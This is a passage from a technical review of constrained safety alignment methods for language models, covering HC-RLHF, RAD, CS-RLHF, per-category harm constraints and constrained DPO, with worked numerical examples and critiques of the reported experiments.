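- The 10% isn't the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe. Suppose training always produced models exactly at the point of failure. The test would reject about nine in ten, and every model that passed would still be one of these.
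- It holds for one use of the test set. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting on the same 4,000 prompts until a model passes loses the guarantee.

Under the theorem, "No Solution Found" also counts as safe by definition, even if the model the developer falls back on is harmful. The printed algorithm compares raw costs with zero, which matches the theorem only when the limit is zero. For a limit of −4, the code has to add 4 to each cost before the test.

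Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts, δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. All 30 models passed the test and were within the limit on a larger dataset. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the 10% maximum that δ sets. Because every candidate was within the limit, the experiment didn't show the test rejecting one that exceeded it.

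For the comparison with Safe RLHF, both methods used the same reward and cost models, which Chittepu and colleagues trained on the Peking University data. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 test prompts for each language model:

| Language model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
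| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The larger gain is in helpfulness, which is surprising because HC-RLHF only tightens the safety constraint. The training algorithm may account for it. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO because it compares two answers to the same prompt instead of using a network to predict the expected score. If the Safe RLHF runs used PPO, as the original method does, the table combines the effects of the different algorithm and the stricter constraint. With 100 prompts, the harmlessness results are also only borderline statistically significant.

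### RAD: comparing whole distributions of cost

An average and a standard deviation still reduce the costs of all the answers to two numbers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. They call the method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

To see what dominance means, take five answers from each of three policies and sort them by cost:

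| Answer | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −4 | −5 | −14 |
| Second | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Middle | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Most harmful | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| **Average** | 1.0 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| **Average of the worst two** | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Policy A has a lower cost than the reference policy in every row. The reference policy's cost has first-order stochastic dominance over A's, meaning that for any level of cost, the reference policy is at least as likely as A to exceed it. Policy B has a much lower average cost, but its most harmful answer is worse than the reference policy's, so neither B nor the reference policy dominates the other. B would do better under a limit on average cost.

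A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the sorted costs, with weights that add up to one and never decrease from the safest answer to the most harmful. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst answers gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the last row shows for the worst 40%. By that measure, A is better than the reference policy and B is worse. A developer might concentrate the weights on the worst answers for a medical chatbot and could use flatter weights for a general assistant.

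If one policy's costs are lower than or equal to another's in every row, then every spectral risk measure is lower or equal too, whatever the weights. A real dominance constraint would therefore control all of them at once. RAD's training constraint is weaker. It adds up the rows in which the policy improves on the reference policy and ignores those in which it gets worse:

average of max(reference cost − policy cost, 0) over the sorted costs ≥ κ.

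A's improvements are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. B's are 10, 8, 2, 1 and 0, which average 4.2. With κ = 3, B passes and A fails, although only A improves on the reference in all five cases. B's score would stay at 4.2 even if its worst answer had a cost of 20.

With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than a limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, and RAD counts only the improvements. Any policy that lowers the average by κ therefore satisfies RAD's constraint, but a policy can satisfy RAD's constraint without lowering the average by κ. Putting the weight on the worst answers solves much of this problem. If only the worst two rows count, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5.

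Chittepu and colleagues prove that a weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the weighted deteriorations. This guarantees the full reduction of κ only if the policy doesn't get worse anywhere the weights are nonzero. They write that the deteriorations typically shrink to near zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't require this.

In training, RAD estimates the sorted costs from the answers in a batch. The sum of improvements has kinks where the two distributions cross, so the method rewrites it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Adding a small term smooths that problem and gives usable gradients. Each answer then receives its reward plus λ times a bonus that grows with the number of cost levels the answer is at or below. λ rises while the total improvement is under κ.

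Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with BeaverTails data, three times for each of seven weightings. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. GPT-4o-mini also compared how the models answered HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Weighting | Safe answers, by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful | Reward against Safe RLHF |
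|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on the first measure, compared with 55% for the model before safety training. The linear, Wang, power and exponential weightings all give more weight to more harmful answers, increasing at different rates. Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD as consistently safer, but the equal and single-percentile weightings did no better than Safe RLHF on the cost model's count and varied between runs by 5 and 10 percentage points.

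The CVaR result is the best evidence that average cost is the wrong target. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, and it gave fewer unsafe answers, though it lost some helpfulness. The power and exponential weightings gained three points of safety without a clear loss of reward. On HarmBench they won more comparisons than they lost, though about half were ties. RAD needed two processors where Safe RLHF needed four, because it doesn't train a network to predict expected scores.

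RAD's safety standard is relative to a reference policy. A model can be safer than a reference that gives 45% unsafe answers and still be unsafe, so κ and the weights have to set how safe the model must be, as the cost threshold does in Safe RLHF.

### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit and colleagues locate the weakness elsewhere, in the adjustable multiplier and the cost model. Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) maximizes

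average r(x,y) − λ · max(average c(x,y) − τ, 0),

plus the usual KL penalty, with λ fixed throughout. This looks like RePO's objective, but it takes the average before cutting off the negative part. In the two-prompt case the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each answer, because a limit on the worst possible answer would make training brittle.

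In the factory example, the cap was 20 tonnes and the correct price was 2. A price of 3 on every tonne made the factory waste half its allowance, but a price of 3 only on tonnes above the cap does not. Each hour switched from clean to dirty adds 4 units of output and 2 tonnes. Below the cap those tonnes carry no charge, so the factory switches until it reaches 20 tonnes. Above the cap they would cost 6 units, more than the output gained, so it stops. Any price above 2 gives the same plan, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact multiplier. Optimization theory calls this kind of fixed charge above the cap an exact penalty.

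Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy for their objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. Their proof assumes that the best policy within the limit doesn't have a negative reward, although reward scores are often negative. Without that assumption, λ has to be at least 2R/ε. If rewards range from −10 to 10 and the developer accepts an excess of 0.05, that minimum is 400.

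The experiments used far smaller values of λ. One run kept λ at 30, where the corrected bound allows an excess of 0.67. The cost in CS-RLHF is a probability between 0 and 1, so the bound is almost uninformative. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they don't use R to choose λ, and they picked a value by trying several.

Those trials also raise doubts about whether the exact-penalty argument holds in practice. With λ varying between 3 and 10, only about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) were on the safe side. With λ fixed at 30, all of them were, but helpfulness dropped sharply. In theory, once the penalty is large enough, increasing it further doesn't reduce helpfulness, because the penalty is zero when the policy meets the limit. In training, however, the average is estimated from noisy batches. Whenever a batch exceeds the limit,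 the full penalty applies to every answer in it, including those barely on the safe side, and a λ of 30 makes its effect large.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model. They retrained the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and added a layer that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The training data include harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Any content that could help a wrongdoer counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intention.

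The original cost model's sensitivity to individual words prompted the change. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The original model scored it 0.80, which is unsafe, and the new one scored it 0.05. On a larger scale, both cost models judged answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts then checked the answers that each had marked safe:

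| Answers from | Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Original | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Original | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | New | 898 | 842 |

The original cost model was usually right when it marked an answer safe, but it missed most safe answers. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on XSTest, a public benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. On Safe RLHF's answers, the original model scored 0.07, the new one 0.91 and human reviewers 0.89.

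These figures are hard to reconcile with other tests. Peng and colleagues found that the original group's first-round cost model rated 90.6% of Beaver-v1's answers safe, while Pandit and colleagues report 9.4% for Safe RLHF. The prompts differed, and the two teams may have used different versions of the cost model or different cutoffs. A reversed sign would turn one figure into the other, but then most of the 94 answers should have been harmful, and the experts judged 86 of them safe.

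Human reviewers judged that Safe RLHF's model answered 221 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts properly, compared with 225 for CS-RLHF. A policy trained against a cost model that rejected nine answers in ten would probably refuse far more often, so this result is also evidence against the most extreme reading. The individual examples show that the original model makes keyword errors, but the figure of 94 in 1,000 is weak evidence of how common they are.

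Human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. They preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 677 times to 455 on harmlessness and 602 times to 503 on helpfulness, and the rest were ties. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers safe and only 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the same cost model was also used to train the CS-RLHF policy. Pandit and colleagues didn't test the new cost model and the fixed penalty separately, so the gains could come from the cost model alone.

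The guarantee in CS-RLHF is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. A certificate should let a developer check a finished model, but the theorem describes the ideal solution of the training problem, which PPO may not reach. The theorem also bounds only an average of learned scores, and for the λ in use, the bound rules out almost nothing. CS-RLHF has no held-out test like the one in HC-RLHF, which comes much closer to a certificate, though it also covers only an average of learned scores.

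A cost between 0 and 1 does have an advantage that Pandit and colleagues don't develop. Because no cost is negative, an average of τ means that the share of answers with a cost of 0.5 or more is at most 2τ. With a limit of 0.05 on the average, the cost model would therefore classify at most 10% of answers as unsafe. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so its average gives no such bound unless the developer knows the lowest possible cost.

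### How the methods compare

Applying each method's quantity to the three policies in the RAD example shows how much the choice matters. Lower is better in every row:

| Quantity | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: average cost | 1.0 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| CS-RLHF: average cost above a limit of zero | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| HC-RLHF: average + 0.5 standard deviations | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
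| RePO: average positive part | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| RAD with CVaR weights: average of the worst 40% | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Safe RLHF prefers B, the policy with the worst single answer, and CS-RLHF doesn't distinguish between A and B. The other three prefer A. Only RePO and the tail-weighted form of RAD rate B as worse than the reference policy. (RAD trains on improvements in the last row and not on the row itself.)

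The formal guarantees don't follow the same order:

| Method | What the theory establishes | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RePO | Every answer has a cost of zero or less, but only with an unlimited penalty | Higher average reward |
| HC-RLHF | At most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost is over the limit | Preferred by GPT-4o-mini |
| RAD | Lower weighted risk than the reference policy, if no part of the distribution that counts gets worse | Similar for four weightings, lower for three |
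| CS-RLHF | The ideal policy exceeds the average limit by at most ε, if λ is large enough | Preferred by human judges, 602 to 503 |

HC-RLHF has the firmest guarantee, but the guarantee covers average cost, which lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. RePO targets individual answers but guarantees nothing about the finished model. None of the four papers combines the two approaches, but a developer could do so by running HC-RLHF's test on the positive part of the cost, or on the share of answers with cost above zero, and setting the limit slightly above zero.

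Most of these comparisons unexpectedly show no loss of helpfulness. Every policy that satisfies RePO's rule also satisfies an average limit of zero, so the best policy under the average limit must have at least as high a reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Yet RePO's models had higher rewards than Safe RLHF's, probably because the Safe RLHF models were far from the best policy under their own constraint. Beaver-v1 had an average cost of −12.5 on the test prompts when its limit was zero, so it had probably given up helpfulness for safety that the constraint didn't require. A fairer test would use the same training algorithm for each method and tune Safe RLHF until its average cost is close to its limit.

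## Separate constraints for separate kinds of harm

The methods in the previous section count all harm on one scale, whether an answer explains how to build a weapon or reveals someone's address. A model can therefore meet its limit while failing badly on one kind of harm. Suppose 10% of the training prompts concern self-harm and the answers to them have an average cost of 4, while the answers to all other prompts average −1.5. The overall average is

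0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · (−1.5) = −0.95,

which satisfies a limit of zero. Yet an answer with a cost of 4 has about a 98% chance of being unsafe. Since the average is under the limit, λ falls, and training puts less weight on harm of every kind. The self-harm average could climb to 13.5 before the overall average reached zero. If self-harm prompts made up only 1% of the mix, it could climb to 148.5, so a rare category has almost no protection.

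Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, measured a real case in which an average hid the result for one category of harm. They compared methods that make a model safer by editing its internal activations as it answers, without retraining it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 harmful BeaverTails prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model handled safely.

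| Category | No steering | K-Steering | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Drugs | 60.5 | 72.5 | 93.0 |
| Financial crime | 62.5 | 74.5 | 91.0 |
| Privacy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 92.0 |
| Self-harm | 86.5 | 70.0 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.5 | 85.0 | 98.0 |
| Violence | 60.5 | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| **Average** | 72.4 | 77.7 | 92.7 |

K-Steering, an earlier method, raised average safety by 5 points but lowered safety on self-harm by 16.5, too large a drop to be sampling noise. CAM-Steer, which Wang and colleagues propose, estimates the risk in each category separately and improved safety in all seven. Neither method trains a model under a constraint, so the table doesn't show how often Safe RLHF raises average safety while making a category worse.

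### A cost model, a limit and a multiplier for each category

The direct remedy is to give each of K categories its own cost model c_k and its own limit τ_k:

maximize average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average c_k(x,y) ≤ τ_k for every k from 1 to K.

Li and colleagues write the problem in this form in their work on optimistic updates, except that their constraints are minimum scores and they allow several qualities to be maximized at fixed weights. Each constraint gets its own multiplier λ_k. For fixed multipliers, the best policy has the same form as with one constraint, with r − λ₁c₁ − … − λ_K c_K in place of r − λc. Each multiplier then moves according to its own category:

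λ_k(new) = max(λ_k(old) + α · (average c_k − τ_k), 0).

In the example, suppose every multiplier starts at 1, α is 0.04, and all limits are zero. After one update, the self-harm multiplier rises to 1.16, and the multiplier for a category with an average cost of −1.5 falls to 0.94. If nothing else changes, the second multiplier reaches zero after 17 updates in total.

Separate constraints work only if each average covers the right prompts. Li and colleagues average every constraint over the same full set. If the self-harm cost model gives −1.5 to answers about cooking and tax law, its average over all prompts is −0.95 again, and the separate model has changed nothing. One solution is to average each cost only over prompts in its own category. Another is to use a cost that can't be negative, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Limiting that cost limits the rate of harmful answers,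 but the limit has to account for the size of the category. If self-harm prompts are a tenth of the mix, a limit of 1% of all prompts allows harmful answers to 10% of self-harm prompts.

The multipliers also affect one another, because they all act on the same answers. With one constraint, the variance of the cost determined how strongly the policy responded to λ. With several, the covariance plays that role:

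change in average c_j per unit of λ_k = −covariance(c_j, c_k) / β,

where the covariance is taken among the answers the policy might give to a prompt, then averaged over prompts. Raising one category's multiplier therefore lowers the cost of any other category that tends to go wrong in the same answers, and raises the cost of any category that goes wrong in the alternatives.

### When two constraints conflict

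Suppose a user asks how to find the home address of a friend who has posted about wanting to die and has stopped replying. Revealing the address risks a privacy violation, and refusing to help leaves the friend in danger. The reference policy gives three answers equal probability, β = 1, and both costs have a limit of −0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Privacy cost | Self-harm cost | Share with no penalty | Share with privacy λ = 0.67 |
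|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to find the address | 2 | 2 | −2 | 71% | 22% |
| Flat refusal | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4% | 16% |
| How to have emergency services check on the friend | 1 | −1 | −1 | 26% | 62% |

Without a penalty, the privacy cost averages 1.08, which exceeds its limit, while the self-harm cost averages −1.60, well within its own. A privacy multiplier of about 0.67 lowers the privacy cost to −0.5. It also raises the self-harm cost to −0.73, because some of the probability moves to the refusal, but this is still within the limit, so the self-harm multiplier stays at zero.

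Without the third answer, the two costs of each remaining answer add up to zero, so any policy's two average costs also add up to zero. The limits require those averages to add up to −1 or less, so no policy can meet both limits, although each can be met alone. This is why Slater's condition, in Li and colleagues' version, requires a single policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin.

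In training, the policy would settle at an even split between the address and the refusal, exceeding both limits by 0.5. Both multipliers would then rise at the same rate forever without changing the answers, because equal increases cancel out. A developer who sees two multipliers rising together while neither violation shrinks should suspect such a conflict. The rising multipliers help only if the model sometimes samples an answer like the third one, whose score rises by 2 points for every point both multipliers gain. Otherwise, someone has to loosen a limit or add examples of a better answer to the training data.

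Li and colleagues' convergence proof covers any number of constraints, but the step sizes they suggest shrink with the square root of that number. Going from one constraint to 14 would make the steps about 3.7 times smaller. Their language-model experiment used only one cost model, so it doesn't test how multiple constraints interact.

### Multipliers that don't have their intended effect

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained with several constraints at once in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is above or below the group's average. GRPO needs no extra network to predict expected scores.

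Girgis and colleagues show that combining the reward and the weighted costs into one score and then standardizing that score distorts the weights. The effective weight on a cost becomes λ_k times the standard deviation of that cost, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. If two categories have the same λ but their costs have standard deviations of 2 and 10, the second counts five times as much. Cost models trained separately for each category would probably have different standard deviations. Changing either multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the combined score, and with it the effective weight on everything else. Standardizing the reward and each cost separately before combining them avoids this distortion.

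They tested both versions on a driving task, using a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. When they standardized the combined score, the drivable-area multiplier rose nearly to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero, but the model still missed the drivable-area target. With separate standardization, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, the collision multiplier rose sharply because collisions had become more common. On test scenes from real driving, drivable-area compliance was 78.9% before this training, 88.7% after training with combined standardization and 92.8% with separate standardization, still short of 99%.

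The constraints' multipliers and the weight on the reward always add up to 1, so no multiplier can grow without bound. But if the model can't satisfy one constraint, that constraint's multiplier may take up most of the total and leave little for the others.

Girgis and colleagues also tested language models on grade-school maths problems, rewarding short answers under constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. With a 7-billion-parameter model, separate standardization gave 88.7% correct answers, compared with 73.1% for the combined score. A PPO version with multipliers reached 89.1%. These experiments test how several multipliers behave, but none of the constraints concerns harm.

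Limiting the size of a multiplier can also cause problems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method that has one multiplier per reward model and passes each through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. Tanh is nearly flat at its ends, so a multiplier that had grown large stayed high long after the model met the constraint. In an experiment with a single reward model, replacing tanh with a simple cutoff solved this.

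### Experiments on kinds of harm

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits on two groups of harms by filtering a language model's answers rather than training the model. Alpaca-7B answered 1,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, half for setting the filters and half for testing them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, supplied two harm scores. The first averaged its probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the second averaged those for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. A third score measured how low a probability Alpaca-7B had assigned to its own words. If any score exceeded its threshold, the filter replaced the answer with "Sorry, I can't answer that."

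However, each constraint limits the unhelpfulness of the refusals its filter causes, rather than the harm in the answers. Joshi and colleagues measure this unhelpfulness with the Peking University group's reward model, and a larger budget permits more refusals. Over ten random splits of the data, the method used its three budgets accurately and did better on the helpfulness objective than an existing method, Learn then Test. But the rate at which harmful answers could get through depended on the refusal budgets and had no limit of its own. The scores are also averaged across the categories in a group, so an answer that certainly concerns weapons and nothing else in its group scores only a third.

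Another approach is to learn the constraints from data. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) learns a set of linear limits on a language model's internal representation of a text. A text counts as safe only if its representation is within every limit, so being far inside one limit can't make up for breaking another. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each side ("facet") is one constraint. The training data needs only safe-or-unsafe labels. Training requires each unsafe example to break at least one limit and each safe example to stay within all of them.

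While the model writes, the method moves any representation outside the polytope back inside. Across nine ways of attacking a model's safety training, the average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. Chen and colleagues had trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective attacks on each model, so the averages include some types of attack used in training. Under many attacks, Ministral-8B's answers also became incoherent.

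Adding constraints helped up to a point. With 20 facets, Llama-2 resisted nearly all attacks, and the other two models improved up to about 30. For Ministral, accuracy in classifying BeaverTails texts rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40. Some facets specialized without any category labels. On texts about child abuse, one responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. But a facet may cover several categories or none, so a developer can't set a limit on self-harm by adjusting one facet. Many facets also stayed inactive. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes a term in the training loss meant to make the model use its facets more evenly.

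The severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF (minor, moderate and severe) are another way to divide harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that take images, also sorts answers by level of harm, but it trains with one cost term and one multiplier, so the levels have no separate limits.

Nested limits on severity would be simpler than separate limits for each category of harm. A developer could allow severe harm in 0.1% of answers, moderate or severe harm in 1%, and any harm in 5%. A severe answer would count against all three limits and be penalized by λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, a moderate one by λ₂ + λ₃, and a minor one by λ₃, so the penalty would never fall as severity rises. Nested categories never have negative covariance, so tightening one limit would not make another harder to meet. The strictest limit would be hard to check, because that takes about 3,000 labelled answers with no severe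 harm among them.

### What the extra constraints cost

BeaverTails has roughly 55,000 distinct unsafe question-answer pairs, or about 4,000 for each of its 14 categories if they are evenly divided, and rare categories have fewer. A bigger obstacle is that the rankings cover only overall harmlessness, so they don't show which of two answers is worse on privacy, for example. Cost models trained on this data for each category would therefore be plain classifiers, with the weaker training signal already described.

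Separate constraints also make training estimates noisier. If 10% of a batch of 128 answers are about self-harm, the average self-harm cost is based on about 13 answers. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, that average has a standard error of 2.8, compared with 0.9 for the average over the whole batch. The self-harm multiplier would therefore respond largely to noise unless it used a longer moving average, which would make it slower to react to real violations.

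Separate constraints can also require much more memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) lists the need to train three models as a drawback of Safe RLHF. With PPO, the method also needs the reference policy and two networks that predict expected reward and cost, which makes six networks of about 14 GB each at 7 billion parameters. Giving each of 14 categories its own cost model and predictor would raise the total to 32 networks, or about 450 GB before counting the optimizer's memory. A single cost model with 14 outputs would avoid most of this increase, and GRPO would remove the predictors.

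Each category also needs its own limit. Trying five values for one limit takes five training runs, but trying every combination of five values for each of 14 limits would take about six billion. In practice many of the multipliers would probably be near zero, so the developer could adjust only the limits that bind.

Testing many limits at once makes false passes more likely. If HC-RLHF's held-out test ran separately on 14 categories with a 10% error rate each, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be far above 10%. The simplest way to keep the overall rate at 10% is to allow each test an error rate of about 0.7%. With 4,000 test prompts split evenly and a standard deviation of 10, a category would then have to average about 1.5 below its limit to pass, compared with 0.2 for a single test using all 4,000 prompts. Learn then Test uses this kind of correction, but Joshi and colleagues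 criticize it as too cautious. Their filters run in a fixed order, so an answer that the first filter stops never counts against the second.

Overlapping categories make the multipliers harder to interpret. Instructions for making drugs to sell may count as both a drug offence and a financial crime, so both penalties apply. If two categories always had the same cost, only the sum of their multipliers would affect the answers, and training could divide that sum between them in any way. One category's multiplier could therefore be zero even if the model needed a penalty to be safe in that category.

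### Cheaper alternatives

The simplest alternative is to keep one cost and tighten its limit. Suppose each extra unit of λ lowers the average cost by 2 points for self-harm and by 1 point for the other categories. Bringing self-harm from 4 to 0 takes 2 units, which also lowers the other categories from −1.5 to −3.5. The overall limit then has to be about −3.15, and the model becomes more cautious on the 90% of prompts that aren't about self-harm.

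A developer could also score each answer by its worst category, so that low scores in safe categories can't offset a high score in an unsafe one. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) does this when it evaluates models. It takes the highest of a classifier's category probabilities for each answer to 700 harmful prompts and counts any above 0.4 as harmful. Using the worst-category score as a training cost doesn't fix the averaging example, though. If each prompt's worst category is the one it concerns, the scores are still 4 on a tenth of the prompts and −1.5 on the rest, for an average of −0.95. Counting only positive costs, as RePO does, would fix this, since the average would then be at least 0.4.

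Combining the worst-category score with RePO's rule needs only one limit and one multiplier, and it penalizes harm of any kind without making safe answers more cautious. It can't set a stricter limit for weapons than for insults, because all categories share that limit and multiplier. It also does little to discourage the lesser harms in an answer with several. If an answer scores 3 on privacy and 2.9 on fraud, removing the fraud doesn't lower its cost. Such combinations occur in practice, and some safety methods handle them badly. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B prompts that involved four categories, K-Steering reduced the share of safe responses from 83.5% to 76%.

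Sampling more prompts from the failing category raises the average cost. If self-harm prompts average 4, the other categories average −1.5, and self-harm has a share s of the mix, the overall average is 5.5s − 1.5. This exceeds zero once s passes 27%, so the constraint binds and λ rises. But if half the prompts are about self-harm and the other categories stay at −1.5, the constraint stops binding while self-harm still averages 1.5, which is above the limit.

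In theory, oversampling also can't replace a separate multiplier. For a given λ, the best policy for a prompt depends on the reward, the cost and the reference policy, not on how often the prompt appears. More self-harm prompts therefore change the ideal answers only by raising the shared λ, which makes the answers to every other prompt more cautious. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so extra training on a weak category probably helps even if λ stays the same. Dai and colleagues relied on something similar when they added red-team prompts in later rounds.

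A developer can get most of the benefit of separate constraints from a single cost model by averaging its scores within each category of prompt and giving each category its own multiplier. The self-harm average of 4 would then raise only the self-harm multiplier. This requires a category label for each training prompt, which a classifier could supply, but no extra cost models or rankings. All the limits would be on one scale, and a prompt that belongs to two categories would carry both multipliers. The weakness is that the labels depend only on the prompt, so a response that reveals a celebrity's home address would not count towards the privacy limit if the prompt was a harmless question about the celebrity's career.

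## Constrained variants of direct preference optimization

Safe RLHF keeps six networks in memory, most of them only to score answers for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. DPO works well with a single preference, but adding a limit on harm cost is difficult.

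### How DPO works

Without a cost limit, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference. DPO therefore puts log-probability ratios where the reward model's scores would go. It minimizes

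−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))),

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l is the other one.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 82% of the time, and the reference policy chooses evenly between them. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model also gives A 82% of the time. Fitting a reward model and then running ideal reinforcement learning would produce the same policy. DPO reaches it by supervised learning on a fixed dataset, with only the model and the frozen reference policy in memory.

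### Why a cost limit is awkward

A cost limit replaces the reward r with r − λc, so DPO would need human comparisons based on r − λc, but Safe RLHF's data only ranks responses separately for helpfulness and harm.

The dangerous prompt from earlier sections shows the difficulty. Full compliance has reward 2 and cost 2, for a combined score of 2 − 2λ. The safe, useful answer has reward 1 and cost −1, for a combined score of 1 + λ. Full compliance should win 73% of comparisons at λ = 0, 48% at λ = 0.36, the value that meets a cost limit of zero, and only 12% at λ = 1. The correct label changes at λ = 1/3, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost.

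For other pairs, the preferred answer changes at different values of λ. A flat refusal (reward −1, cost −3) is preferred to full compliance once λ passes 0.6, and to the useful answer once λ passes 1. Only pairs in which one answer is both more helpful and safer keep the same label at every λ. Labelling the rest requires the size of the differences in reward and cost, which rankings don't include, and the value of λ, which Safe RLHF finds only by training.

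### Relabelling the data as λ changes

C-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues used to train Llama-2-7B under a cost limit of zero, recomputes the labels whenever λ changes. They scored both answers in 15,000 BeaverTails pairs with the Peking University group's released reward and cost models, then repeated four steps for up to 15 rounds:

1. In each pair, mark the answer with the higher r − λc as preferred.
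2. Train the language model with DPO on these labels.
3. Sample four answers to each of 1,000 prompts and average their costs.
4. Raise λ if the average exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.

λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4 after about eight rounds. Of the models that met the limit, the procedure returns the one with the highest average reward.

Under Slater's condition, the best policy for the right λ also solves the constrained problem, and Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the relabelled data finds the best policy for a given λ. The proof requires a very large dataset whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for r − λc, but their implementation always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred. At λ = 0.36, the useful answer scores only 0.08 higher than full compliance, so it should be preferred in 52% of comparisons. The implementation prefers it in all of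 them, just as it would if the gap were 8.

Without the constraint, DPO trained for helpfulness reached an average reward of 6.16, but its average cost rose to 12.45, above the starting model's. C-DPO earned more reward than Beaver-v1 but had a higher average cost. The comparison is weak because the reward and cost models that supplied C-DPO's labels also scored the results, and Beaver-v1 started from a different model. C-DPO runs on a single 40 GB processor, but it still needs both scoring models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up one of DPO's main advantages.

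### Training for helpfulness and then for safety

Akifumi Wachi and others avoid relabelling in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which calls its method SACPO. It relies on a way of splitting the formula for the best policy:

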